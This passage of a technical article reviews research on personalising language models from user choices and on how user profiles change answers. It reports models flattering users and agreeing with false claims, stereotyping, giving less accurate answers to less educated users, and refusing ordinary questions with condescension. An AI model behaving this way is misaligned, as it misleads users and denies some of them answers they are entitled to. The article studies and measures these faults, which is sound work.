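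The developer should also compare simulated and real raters on the share of each group that chose each answer, and on the size and direction of the gap between groups. These comparisons would catch a simulated rater that gives everyone in a group the same answer. Rerunning the simulation cannot replace comparison with real people. *Consistently Wrong*, a post on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), describes a study that repeated a survey on meat alternatives in three weekly waves, with human samples and 21 synthetic datasets. The synthetic samples became good at reproducing their own earlier results, but not equally good at reproducing people's.

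A simulated panel that passes a test for one purpose may be unsuitable for another. PRISM-X's simulated participants would have been adequate for a rough ranking of four models, but not for writing preference pairs on behalf of individuals. A panel also needs to be tested again on new topics. THESEUS came within about two points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions.

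In the example, the developer could accept simulated judgements for group A on the tested topics and spend the remaining budget on real raters from group B. The developer would also be wise to keep some of the human judgements out of training, so that they can be used to repeat the test on the next version of the simulated rater.

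## Training a model to answer each user differently

Besides checking a simulation against real people's choices, a developer can use a person's past choices to change the answers that person gets, if the dataset records who made each choice.

For example, a nurse might judge 20 pairs of answers and usually pick the shorter one, except when the longer one contains figures. The developer could put the nurse's profile in the system prompt. A language model could instead use the 20 choices to write a persona, such as "wants brief answers but expects figures". Or training could turn the choices into a set of numbers that the model takes as input with every question, so nobody has to put the preference into words.

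| | Profile in the prompt | Persona inferred from choices | Learned numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer needs | Facts or statements from the user | Some choices by the user | Choices by many users, and a training run |
| Can the user read and correct it? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What a new user has to do | Fill in a form | Make a handful of choices | Depends on the method |

### Writing a persona from past choices

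In SynthesizeMe, a method by Ryan and colleagues, a language model reads a prompt and two answers, predicts which answer the user picked and guesses why. The method discards explanations that led to wrong predictions. It repeats this ten times on random subsets of the user's choices and keeps the explanations that best predict the user's other choices. The model writes a persona from these, then searches for the past choices that are most useful as examples. The persona and examples form a prompt that helps a model judge answers on the user's behalf.

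Ryan and colleagues tested this on 723 PRISM participants and 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models. They kept only pairs on which five judging models disagreed, so the test is hard. These are the PRISM results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the model has to go on | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 54.4% |
| Demographics | 53.9% |
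| Notes on the user from earlier conversations | 54.2% |
| Inferred persona | 53.8% |
| Examples of the user's choices | 57.8% |
| Inferred persona and examples | 57.0% |
| Reward model trained on everyone's choices | 63.5% |
| The same reward model with inferred personas and no examples | 64.0% |

None of the written descriptions helped by itself, but examples of past choices added about three points. The reward model in the seventh row did far better with no information about the user, though it was trained on thousands of comparisons from the same dataset and the judging model was not. Information about what PRISM participants generally like helped more than these details about one of them. The gain from adding personas to the reward model was within the margin of error.

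GPT-4o-mini compared the personas with what participants had said they wanted from an AI model. It rated 56% of the 70B model's personas a strong match, compared with 46% to 47% when it paired them with a random participant's statement. The personas therefore had some basis, but much of each one must describe things that many people want, such as accurate answers. More data would probably help, since accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose by about 0.8 percentage points with each additional choice.

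### Learning a set of numbers for each user

A language model converts each token, a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers before processing it. P-DPO, Li and colleagues' personalised version of DPO, puts extra lists that don't correspond to actual words in front of the prompt. Training adjusts these lists together with the model so that they shift its answers towards those the user picked. Each user $u$ has their own set of lists, and there is also a generic set, $u_0$, for no particular user.

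Each preference pair enters the loss twice, once with the user's own set and once with the generic one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{P-DPO}} = -\alpha \log \sigma(m_u) - (1-\alpha) \log \sigma(m_0)$$

$$m_u = \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y_w \mid x, u)}{p_{\text{start}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y_l \mid x, u)}{p_{\text{start}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The user-specific margin $m_u$ measures how far training has moved the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one when the model is given this user's numbers. The starting model is given no user's numbers, so it is the same reference point for every user. The generic margin $m_0$ is the same calculation with $u_0$ in place of $u$. The weight $\alpha$ divides the training between the two margins. At $\alpha = 1$ the generic set would not be trained, and at $\alpha = 0$ the method would reduce to ordinary pooled DPO.

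Suppose the two terms have equal weight, so $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the nurse has picked the shorter of two answers. The model already favours that answer when it reads the nurse's numbers, with a margin of 2, but has no preference when it reads the generic set, with a margin of 0. The loss is

$$0.5 \times 0.127 + 0.5 \times 0.693 \approx 0.41$$

The generic term contributes most of the loss and most of the gradient. The size of the gradient on each margin is proportional to $1 - \sigma(m)$, which is 0.12 for the nurse's margin and 0.50 for the generic one. If another rater picks the longer answer of the same pair, that choice moves the generic margin back towards zero, while the two raters' own margins can grow in opposite directions. The generic set therefore learns the preferences that raters share, while the individual sets learn how raters differ.

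Participants in PRISM typically have six conversations each, which is very little data for learning a separate set of numbers for each person. Li and colleagues therefore also tried building each user's set as a weighted mixture of a few shared sets. If each set has ten lists of 4,096 numbers, the list length for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, separate sets for 1,500 people would contain about 61 million numbers, while ten shared sets would contain about 410,000, plus ten weights per user.

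Li and colleagues relabeled ten workers' comparisons of Reddit summaries so that seven workers always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. The trained model wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the three. An empty summary is the correct solution, because someone who always picks the shorter text never indicates when it has become too short. The method can learn opposite preferences without any written description, but it can also extend a preference well beyond anything in the data.

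### Users the model has never met

P-DPO gives an unknown user the generic set. In the earlier example, where 70 of 100 raters favoured going back to work, a new parent would get the back-to-work answer even if they resembled the other 30. A version that uses only identifiers therefore treats every new user much as a pooled model would. Li and colleagues' full method can also use a written profile, which gives it information about the specific user.

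*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) avoids this limitation by training a second network, an encoder, to estimate the numbers from a few of a person's choices. A reward model uses the estimate to score answers for that person. A newcomer could answer between two and eight questions and get personalised scores without another training run. Training rewards the encoder for estimates that predict the person's other choices and penalises estimates that stray far from a common starting distribution, which discourages extreme guesses from little evidence. The encoder also outputs a measure of its uncertainty, so a developer can ask the most informative questions first. In simulated robot tasks, this halved the number of questions needed.

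The language tests used constructed users, including one who always preferred the more helpful answer and another who always preferred the more honest one. The researchers removed pairs on which these users agreed. A reward model based on Llama 2 7B predicted 76% of the users' choices with the method and 47% without it. Real people are less consistent, and when Ryan and colleagues applied the method to PRISM participants with an 8B model, it predicted 58.2% of choices. A pooled reward model, again trained on more data, predicted 64.3%.

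Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, represent each user as a weighted combination of shared reward functions. If one function scored brevity and another warmth, for example, two weights would describe a user. Their method estimates the weights from ten of the user's responses. In a test with real people, its answers beat GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time. This comparison doesn't show whether the individual weights did better than pooled tuning or a well-written prompt would have.

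### Four models and 530 returning participants

PRISM-X, the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, compared these approaches directly, using the people whose data had trained the models. In September 2025, nearly two years after the original study, 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries came back to test four models:

- **Base:** Llama 3.1 8B as Meta released it.
- **Pooled tuning:** the same model after DPO on all PRISM participants' choices.
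- **Personalised tuning:** the same model after P-DPO, with ten lists of numbers per participant and equal weights in the loss.
- **Profile prompting:** an untuned Llama model with a user profile in its system prompt. The researchers randomly gave each participant an 8B or a 70B model, and either a demographic profile or a fuller one. The fuller profile added the participant's own statement of preferences and a summary that GPT-4o wrote from their past conversations and choices.

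Participants didn't know which model was which. In each of the four trials, they picked the best reply to their opening message before continuing the conversations. Afterwards, they ranked the models, rated them from 0 to 100, and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription to each.

| | Personalised tuning | Pooled tuning | Base | Profile prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice after one reply | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
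| Odds of ranking first after the conversation, relative to base | 1.70 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Rating relative to base | +5.8 | +4.3 | 0 | −3.6 |
| Weekly price relative to base | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | 0 | −$0.22 |

If participants had chosen at random, each model would have received about 25% of first choices. The shares come from the 1,984 trials in which all four models worked properly. The subscription prices were hypothetical. The models ranked in the same order on all four measures. The tuned models kept their advantage in conversations about emotional wellbeing, which the original PRISM study did not cover.

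### Why individual data added so little

Pooled tuning alone raised ratings three quarters as much as personalised tuning did. In the final rankings, the personalised model had an estimated 51% chance of beating the pooled one. It was the first choice more often, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests.

The 1.5-point lead in ratings is statistically significant but sensitive to how failed replies are handled. The pooled model failed to reply more often than the others, mostly because no processor was free, and participants rated a failed first reply about 56 points lower. Kirk and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, but their robustness checks imply a lead of only 0.7 points after dropping every trial with a failure, and 0.4 after dropping every participant who saw one.

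One likely explanation is that people mostly want the same things from a chatbot, so a pooled model already serves them fairly well. Kirk and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that a pooled model can learn which answers suit which questions, and if participants return to familiar topics in a familiar style, the model can also learn something about the person from the question. Outdated data is a less convincing explanation, because 92% of participants agreed that their 2023 statement of how an AI model should behave still reflected their preferences, even though daily use of language models among them had risen from 5% to 32%.

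Li and colleagues' earlier test on PRISM had suggested a much larger benefit. P-DPO won 62% to 66% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, but GPT-4o judged them while playing the users. The test included only 76 comparisons from 20 users and counted ties as wins for both sides. The models also received written profiles, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. A version that used only identifiers, as PRISM-X did, won 51% of comparisons on the same 20 users and 65% on a sample of 70. These results vary so much that they are a poor basis for deciding whether to collect individual data.

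### How much of the gain was length

Every model in PRISM-X had instructions to write about 50 words, but the tuned models wrote more. Their first replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted ones. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being the first choice by 1.57. On length alone, the odds relative to the base model should therefore have been about

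$$1.57^{0.49} \approx 1.25 \text{ for the tuned models}, \qquad 1.57^{-0.44} \approx 0.82 \text{ for the prompted ones}$$

The actual odds were 1.46 for personalised tuning, 1.31 for pooled tuning and 0.80 for prompting. Length could thus explain nearly all of the penalty for prompting and most of the gain from pooled tuning. Kirk and colleagues' statistical adjustment for length gives a similar picture:

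| Relative to base, before → after adjusting for length | Personalised tuning | Pooled tuning | Profile prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of first choice | 1.46 → 1.14 | 1.31 → 1.02 | 0.80 → 0.98 |
| Odds of ranking first | 1.70 → 1.19 | 1.60 → 1.19 | 0.80 → 1.00 |
| Rating | +5.8 → +3.3 | +4.3 → +2.5 | −3.6 → −2.0 |

After adjusting for answer length, the personalised model still leads the base model, and the researchers interpret this as a sign that individual data captures more than a taste for longer answers. The rankings don't support this, because pooled tuning has exactly the same adjusted lead. First choices are better evidence, with odds of 1.14 for personalised tuning and 1.02 for pooled tuning, though the confidence interval for personalised tuning begins at 1.00.

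The adjustment could also remove too much. A reply may be longer because it contains something useful, and people may keep talking to a model they like, which lengthens the conversation. A cleaner test would compare replies of the same length, which the models did not produce when they were all told to write about 50 words.

### Does the result for prompting apply to stronger models?

Kirk and colleagues found that putting profiles in the prompt made answers less popular, which is surprising because most commercial systems personalise this way. They caution that they used small open models and didn't optimise the prompts, and they expect prompting to work better on leading models.

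Their own data show no improvement with model size. Participants rated the prompted 70B model 6 points lower than the prompted 8B model and picked it less often after the first reply. The fuller profile, which included a summary of past choices, did no better than demographics alone.

The gap between the two sizes also makes the average result harder to interpret. If about half the participants saw each size, an average penalty of 3.6 points means the prompted 8B model scored less than a point below the base model and the prompted 70B model more than 6 points below it. The 8B comparison is fairer because the base model was also an 8B model, and it suggests that adding a profile did little harm. The researchers report no results for a 70B model without a profile, so the prompted 70B model's low ratings could come from the profile or from the way that model writes.

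Ryan and colleagues offer some evidence on stronger models, although they tested how well a model predicts people's choices, not how much people like its answers. For PRISM participants, SynthesizeMe prompts raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 56.1% to 58.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 56.5% to 57.8%. On Chatbot Arena, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 68.1% to 66.4% with the prompts. Ryan and colleagues suggest that Gemini may have been trained on that public data, in which case the prompts would help less. Each figure comes from a single run, and much stronger models have appeared since.

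These results mildly favour prompting when the prompt is based on a person's actual choices. They don't contradict PRISM-X, since a model can identify the answer someone would like without being able to write it. To settle the question, researchers would need to repeat the human experiment with a current leading model, comparing answers of equal length written with and without the profile.

### What raters rewarded besides good answers

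Kirk and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 to score replies from the tuned models and the others on a scale from 1 to 10. The tuned models' replies scored higher on sycophancy, relationship-seeking and specificity. Relationship-seeking covered acting as a friend, for example by claiming to share the user's experiences, and specificity meant giving concrete advice suited to the user's situation.

| Trait | Tuned models compared with the other two | Rating points for each extra point of the trait | Product |
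|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

The middle column adjusts for length and the other traits. Multiplying the two columns roughly shows how much each trait contributed to the tuned models' popularity. Specificity, which most people would want more of, contributed the most. Sycophancy and relationship-seeking together come to 1.8 points, about a quarter of the tuned models' 7-point lead over the other two. This is only a correlation, and other differences between the replies may account for some of it.

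Both forms of tuning had this effect, so it doesn't depend on individual data. People gave higher scores to flattering and friendly replies, and DPO made such replies more likely. The personalised model had the highest average on both traits, by a small margin. Ryan and colleagues warn that personalisation could make sycophancy worse, because the model learns what each user most wants to hear. This could easily happen with P-DPO, since a user who consistently rewards flattery would train their own set of numbers to produce more of it, while pooled tuning would average that user with everyone else.

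Participants rated each conversation within minutes, so their ratings can't show whether a sycophantic or relationship-seeking model serves them well over months. Kirk and colleagues cite other research linking sycophantic models to less considerate behaviour towards other people, and relationship-seeking models to emotional attachment. A developer who tunes on individual choices should therefore measure both traits separately from ratings and not treat a higher rating as proof of a better model.

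### Which personal data people would share

At the end of the experiment, participants rated six kinds of data that a model could use to adapt to them. They scored each kind from 0 to 100 on how useful it would be, how much control they would keep and how comfortable they would feel. The table gives the average of the three scores, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

| Data | Type | Average acceptability |
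|---|---|---|
| Preferences the user has written down | Active | 76 |
| The user's ratings of answers | Active | 73 |
| Full chat history | Passive | 64 |
| Demographics | Passive | 61 |
| Mood, personality or mental health | Passive | 50 |
| Facial expressions and eye movements | Passive | 36 |

Kirk and colleagues call the first two methods active, because the user deliberately supplies the information, and the other four passive. The active methods averaged 74.2 and the passive ones 52.5. Ratings of the passive methods varied widely, from chat history, which most people found tolerable, to cameras, which most did not. Chat history scored 71 for usefulness but only 58 for control, so people could find the method useful and still dislike it.

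P-DPO learns from ratings of answers, one of the two sources that survey participants found most acceptable. They found demographic profiles less acceptable, and the profiles brought no clear benefit in the experiment. But the participants had signed up twice for studies that involved rating answers, so they may be unusually willing to provide ratings. They were also told only that the model would learn from their ratings, not that the result could be a set of numbers that, unlike a written persona, they couldn't read or correct.

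## How user profiles change a model's answers, and how to test for it

A first name or one sentence about the user is sometimes enough to change a model's answer, even if the model has learned nothing from that user's past choices. *ConsistencyAI* (2025), a benchmark that compares the answers different users get to the same question, found both helpful and puzzling differences. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave children simpler answers, in one case comparing border documents to a library card. When users asked Qwen 3 Max, a Chinese model, whether the US–Mexico border is secure, some answers opened with facts about enforcement and others with the border's length. Users who got the enforcement opening were 39 on average, while those who got the length opening were 21 on average and included more women.

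### A rule for separating wanted from unwanted changes

The distinction between an answer's content and its presentation, which *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) also draws, is useful here too. Content includes whether the model helps at all. A developer can then apply this rule:

- **Content** may change only if the user asks for it, a published safety policy requires it, or the profile states something about this person that makes a different answer correct.
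- **Presentation** may also change if the attribute is a good guide to what the person can follow and the content stays the same.

| Profile and request | Change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A nine-year-old asks about border documents | A library-card comparison with the same facts | Wanted, since age nine is a good guide to vocabulary |
| A pregnant user asks about a painkiller | A different medicine | Wanted, since pregnancy changes the correct answer |
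| A 15-year-old asks for romantic role play | A refusal | Wanted, if a published policy requires it |
| A user with little schooling asks about nuclear power | A refusal | Unwanted |
| A young woman asks whether the border is secure | Geography first, enforcement later or not at all | Unwanted if facts are missing, otherwise minor |

The role-play case comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes stricter limits for users under 18 on subjects such as sexual content, eating disorders and age-restricted goods. OpenAI also applies these limits to users it predicts are under 18, so an adult who writes like a teenager could get answers meant for a teenager.

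*Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), which tests models that listen to speech, sets a stricter standard. It accepts adaptation to age or gender only when the user explicitly requests it, because guessing preferences from either can be stereotyping. In one of its tests, the user asks for a product recommendation suited to their voice, and the options differ only in a label such as "Men's". Requiring an explicit request is sensible for shopping but too strict for a child who doesn't know to ask for a simpler explanation. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that suppressing a model's response to signs of age could remove not only stereotypes but also adaptations that protect children.

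### Agreement with the views a biography implies

Perez and colleagues (2022) published a test in which users reveal their views before asking for the model's opinion on politics, philosophy or language research. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports that this work found RLHF did not reduce models' tendency to repeat the user's view, and sometimes increased it.

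Wei and colleagues added a test with correct answers. All but the smallest of Google's Flan-PaLM models almost always rejected false claims such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When a user who said they were a mathematics professor agreed with the claim, these models tended to agree too. Only the prompt had changed, so the models were giving wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly. ChatGPT and Google's Bard showed no significant sycophancy in the researchers' early trials, so the problem already varied between products in 2023.

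Users seldom state their opinions so formally, and newer studies use more natural context. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 US students, who made an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without the participant's history, and measured how often the models avoided telling the user that they had done wrong. Adding a memory profile, a summary of earlier conversations, increased this behavior by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

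The students also rated political explanations. Explanations written with their history reflected their views more closely only when the model could infer those views. In those cases, the difference was about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale.

Agreeing with a user is appropriate when the user is right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, counted only inappropriate agreement, where the model fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw agreement, each for a particular synthetic persona, and tested 14 models, varying the context placed before each message.

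| Material before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, percentage points |
|---|---|
| The persona's own profile | +6.97 |
| The profile, then a long conversation with that persona | +3.53 |
| The profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Long conversations with personal content, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Another persona's profile | Little change |
| A long technical conversation | −1.45 |

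Using another person's profile had little effect, so the cause can't simply be extra text about a user. A matching profile probably makes the claim seem more reasonable, because the researchers wrote the message to suit that person. For the same reason, the experiment is a stress test and doesn't estimate how often this happens to real users.

All 14 models became more agreeable with the matching profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Unlike the 2023 results, the newer ones show that a current model can be given a lot of information about a user and hardly become more agreeable, although many still become noticeably more so. Both newer studies changed only the input to trained models, so these figures measure the effect of the prompt.

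### Stereotyped recommendations

In *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024), Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues posed as users from four American racial groups and asked popular chatbots for recommendations. The chatbots gave racially stereotyped suggestions whether users stated their identity or only hinted at it. When users asked about the influence of their identity, the chatbots obscured it, so a user could easily mistake a stereotype for a neutral suggestion.

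Such recommendations can look like successful personalisation. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) gave seven models demographic profiles and measured how well their answers matched people's values. Average accuracy rose for five of them, by up to 0.27, but only because the models gave people in the same group more similar answers. GPT-5.1's answers to two age groups differed more when the groups were further apart in age (a correlation of 0.64), while Llama 3.1 8B's showed no such pattern. The paper recommends measuring how well a model preserves differences between individuals, because a developer who checks only the group average would reward the stereotyping.

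A recommendation can also be unfair because of what it leaves out. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave 13 models 100 requests for advice from each of 50 personas. They pooled all the suggestions for each request, about 20 on average, and marked which would be useful to each persona. They then generated each personalised answer 20 times to find useful suggestions that a model consistently left out. To link an omission to an attribute, they calculated

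$$\text{exclusion gap} = P(\text{useful option omitted} \mid \text{attribute}) - P(\text{useful option omitted} \mid \text{no attribute})$$

If a model omits "apply for the promotion" from 30% of its answers to women and 18% of its answers to everyone else, the gap is 12 percentage points. Wang and colleagues treat a large gap as evidence that the attribute, in this case gender, caused the omission. But the 50 personas differ in many ways at once, so only a profile swap that changes gender and nothing else would show whether gender was the cause.

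Profiles and retrieved memories worsened this narrowing of options by an average of 41.7% across the models. The newer studies extend the 2024 finding to age and to missing options. They don't show whether racial stereotyping has become more or less common, because they measure different things. They too compare prompts, and they don't identify which training data the stereotypes came from.

### Unequal accuracy and refusals

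A stereotyped restaurant suggestion does little harm compared with a wrong answer to a factual question. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) placed short biographies before 1,817 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 817 came from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 were science exam questions. The biographies varied in education, English proficiency and country of origin.

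On TruthfulQA, all three models in the study were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than with no biography. The science questions showed smaller drops, and GPT-4's were not significant. Country made little difference for educated users, except that Claude 3 Opus did worse for those from Iran. Only Claude refused more often:

| Model | Refusals with no biography | Refusals for less educated, non-native speakers |
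|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.61% | Almost 11% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.95% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.03% |

Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users condescending or mocking. In one refusal, Claude wrote that a question "seems outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Claude also refused to answer questions about nuclear power, anatomy and the 9/11 attacks for less educated users from Iran or Russia, though it answered them for other users.

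A language model wrote many of the biographies, and the researchers acknowledge that these are caricatures, which may exaggerate the effects. They suggest that RLHF may contribute to these effects, because raters who know little about a topic may reward answers that confirm their misconceptions. The experiment shows that the biography in the prompt changed the answers, but it doesn't test this explanation.

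A later paper, *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, asked Llama 3.3 70B the TruthfulQA questions as users with 18 different identities. Accuracy varied with the identity, but measurements of the model's internal knowledge stayed highly stable. The model apparently still had the correct answer but was less likely to give it to some users.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) examined refusals by Google's Gemma 3 12B on 706 prompts that the model had refused in some versions and answered in others. When the prompt stated the user's race, refusal rates differed significantly between racial groups. When dialect conveyed the identity instead, refusals fell sharply. Selecting prompts with mixed results let the researchers compare identical requests, but the rates don't measure how often Gemma refuses ordinary ones.

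Users without a profile can also get worse answers because of how they write. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) gave 34 open-weight models 190,911 variants of real requests for writing help. The models didn't copy misspellings, but they did mirror the user's vocabulary and organisation, and the least fluent prompts received noticeably worse answers. Some mirroring of tone might be welcome in a letter, but someone who asks for help because their English is weak presumably wants the letter to be better written than the request.

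Wang and colleagues tested general ability by rewriting questions from maths, common-sense and knowledge benchmarks as chat messages. The correct answers don't depend on who is asking, yet models given a user profile generally answered less accurately. This evidence covers newer models than the 2024 study did, but the newer tests of refusals and truthfulness used Gemma and Llama, so they don't show whether later versions of Claude still refuse to answer less educated users.

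### What a user's name changes

Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, studied a subtler cue, the user's first name, on a much larger scale. ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. Using 1.1 million real prompts as well as public ones, they generated answers as if the user had a different first name. A language model then judged whether the difference between two answers would reinforce a harmful stereotype.

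Chance makes this hard to measure. Suppose a user asks for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering, and the model picks each meaning half the time whatever the name. In a quarter of pairs, Mary gets teaching projects and John gets engineering ones, which looks like bias. In another quarter, John gets the teaching projects. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract one rate from the other:

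$$\text{net stereotype rate} = P(\text{stereotyped pair}) - P(\text{reversed pair})$$

In the example, the net rate is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. If women got teaching projects 60% of the time and men 40%, the net rate would be 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20.

The net rate of gender stereotypes was below 0.1% on random English prompts. It was higher when users asked for a story, at above 2% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and below 1% for every other model. Rates were generally lower for racial stereotypes, with exceptions such as restaurant recommendations, but the judging model's ratings matched people's ratings less closely for race. Accuracy, clarity and other aspects of quality did not differ significantly by gender or race.

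OpenAI still used a version of this test in its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6. A user gives a typically male or female name, then makes one of more than 600 requests on which GPT-4o Mini had shown high rates of bias. OpenAI considers these requests about ten times as difficult as normal traffic, so it divides the result by ten. Choosing requests this way makes improvement easy to see, but it could make newer models look less biased than they are, because their biases might differ from GPT-4o Mini's and appear mainly on requests that the test leaves out.

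*EconEvals* (2025) also found little effect in an independent test. It measured how impatient six models were in economic decisions when the user had one of 36 names associated with Black or white women or men. Race made no significant difference, and gender did for only one model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which scored 13.0% with women's names and 12.3% with men's. With 12 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, one such result could easily be chance. Names therefore seem to have small effects on current models in the tasks tested, which fits Weeber and colleagues' finding that a name in the system prompt rarely produced a detectable difference. These results are not evidence that explicit profiles are equally harmless.

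### Tracing the effect back to training

Changing only the prompt can show that a model responds to a profile, but not why it learned to. Comparing the same model before and after a stage of training gives better evidence of the cause. Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning, in which a model learns to follow written instructions, made PaLM 8B repeat the user's opinion 26.0% more often. They suggest that the training data may not have taught the model to distinguish a user's opinion from an instruction.

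Eloundou and colleagues found the opposite for names, with stereotyping about 3 to 12 times lower after reinforcement learning than before. Post-training can therefore increase one kind of bias and reduce another, but neither comparison shows which training examples were responsible.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked whether human raters in three preference datasets favoured answers that agreed more with the user. The gap below is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less.

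| Dataset | Gap for all claims | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Raters had only a weak overall preference for agreement, and much of it appeared where agreement was appropriate. But Chatbot Arena's users clearly favoured validation when the user's moral claim was wrong, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured correction. The audit shows preferences that models could learn from the data, but it didn't include training models to find out what they would learn.

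The researchers trained models on the judgements of an automated judge. Claude Opus wrote grading rubrics for 20 values, and the one for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". For each value, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B once with a rubric that emphasised the value and once with a rubric that emphasised its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.88% when the rubric emphasised the value and 36.93% when it emphasised the opposite.

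The difference was in the expected direction for all 20 values, so the rubrics changed the model. However, the researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect, and 20 randomly chosen values had mixed effects. A developer who uses simulated raters should therefore check the rubric for criteria that reward agreement, even if it never mentions sycophancy.

### Training pairs with a fixed answer

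If a profile should not affect the model's answer, a developer can vary the profile in the training data while keeping the correct answer fixed. Wei and colleagues did this with examples from 17 public datasets. They turned each labelled example into a true or false claim, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. They then added a user with a random name, age and university who agreed or disagreed with the claim.

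| Claim | User's opinion | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| True | Agrees | Agree |
| True | Disagrees | Agree |
| False | Agrees | Disagree |
| False | Disagrees | Disagree |

Copying the user gives the right answer in only two of the four cases, so the model has to judge the claim. This training works only if the model knows whether the claim is true. Otherwise, the correct answers look random and the model learns to guess. Wei and colleagues therefore first asked each model about the claims without any user opinion and removed those it got wrong.

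After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, the models repeated users' opinions on subjective questions 4.7% to 10.0% less often. The larger models also rejected almost all false sums, even when the user endorsed them, although the fine-tuning data included no maths. Without the filter, the 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically on the sums. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, agreed with every false sum after fine-tuning, perhaps because it had passed the filter by guessing.

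Wei and colleagues trained the models to imitate correct answers. The same idea works for preference pairs, with the correct answer preferred and the incorrect one rejected under every version of the user. But a developer also needs pairs in which the profile changes the label:

| | Profile should matter | Profile should not matter |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Can I take ibuprofen for back pain? | How does a nuclear power station make electricity? |
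| Profile 1 | A 30-year-old who is 32 weeks pregnant | A farmer who left school at 12 |
| Profile 2 | A healthy 30-year-old who isn't pregnant | A farmer with a university degree |
| Answer A | Yes, at the lowest dose that helps, for a few days | Splitting atoms heats water, and the steam drives a generator |
| Answer B | No, ask a doctor or pharmacist about paracetamol instead | The subject is too technical to go into here |
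| Preferred under profile 1 | B | A |
| Preferred under profile 2 | A | A |

Neither answer about ibuprofen mentions pregnancy, so the model can't pick the right one by looking for a matching word. If the data contained only pairs like the one about nuclear power, the model could do well by ignoring every profile and might then recommend ibuprofen late in pregnancy. If it contained only pairs like the one about ibuprofen, the model might learn that a profile should always change the answer.

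In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) train a model to respond to a prompt with an irrelevant cue, such as a leading question, as it would without the cue. They use the model's own responses as training data, so they don't have to write correct answers by hand, and the data don't become outdated as the model improves. The developer still has to decide which cues are irrelevant. If pregnancy were treated as irrelevant, the training would remove changes to the answer that a pregnant user needs. The training would also preserve any mistake in the model's original answer.

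Developers can also address the problem without changing the model's training. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* removes demographic details that aren't critical to the question, generates neutral content, and then adapts the presentation to the user. This depends on a program correctly separating critical details, such as pregnancy in a question about ibuprofen, from non-critical ones, such as schooling in a question about nuclear power.

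### A paired test for refusals

To check whether a remedy has worked, a developer can run a profile swap on a set of prompts and count the changes. Suppose profile A describes a user who left school early, profile B describes the same user with a degree, and 1,000 harmless prompts give these results:

| | Answered under B | Refused under B |
|---|---|---|
| **Answered under A** | 910 | 20 |
| **Refused under A** | 40 | 30 |

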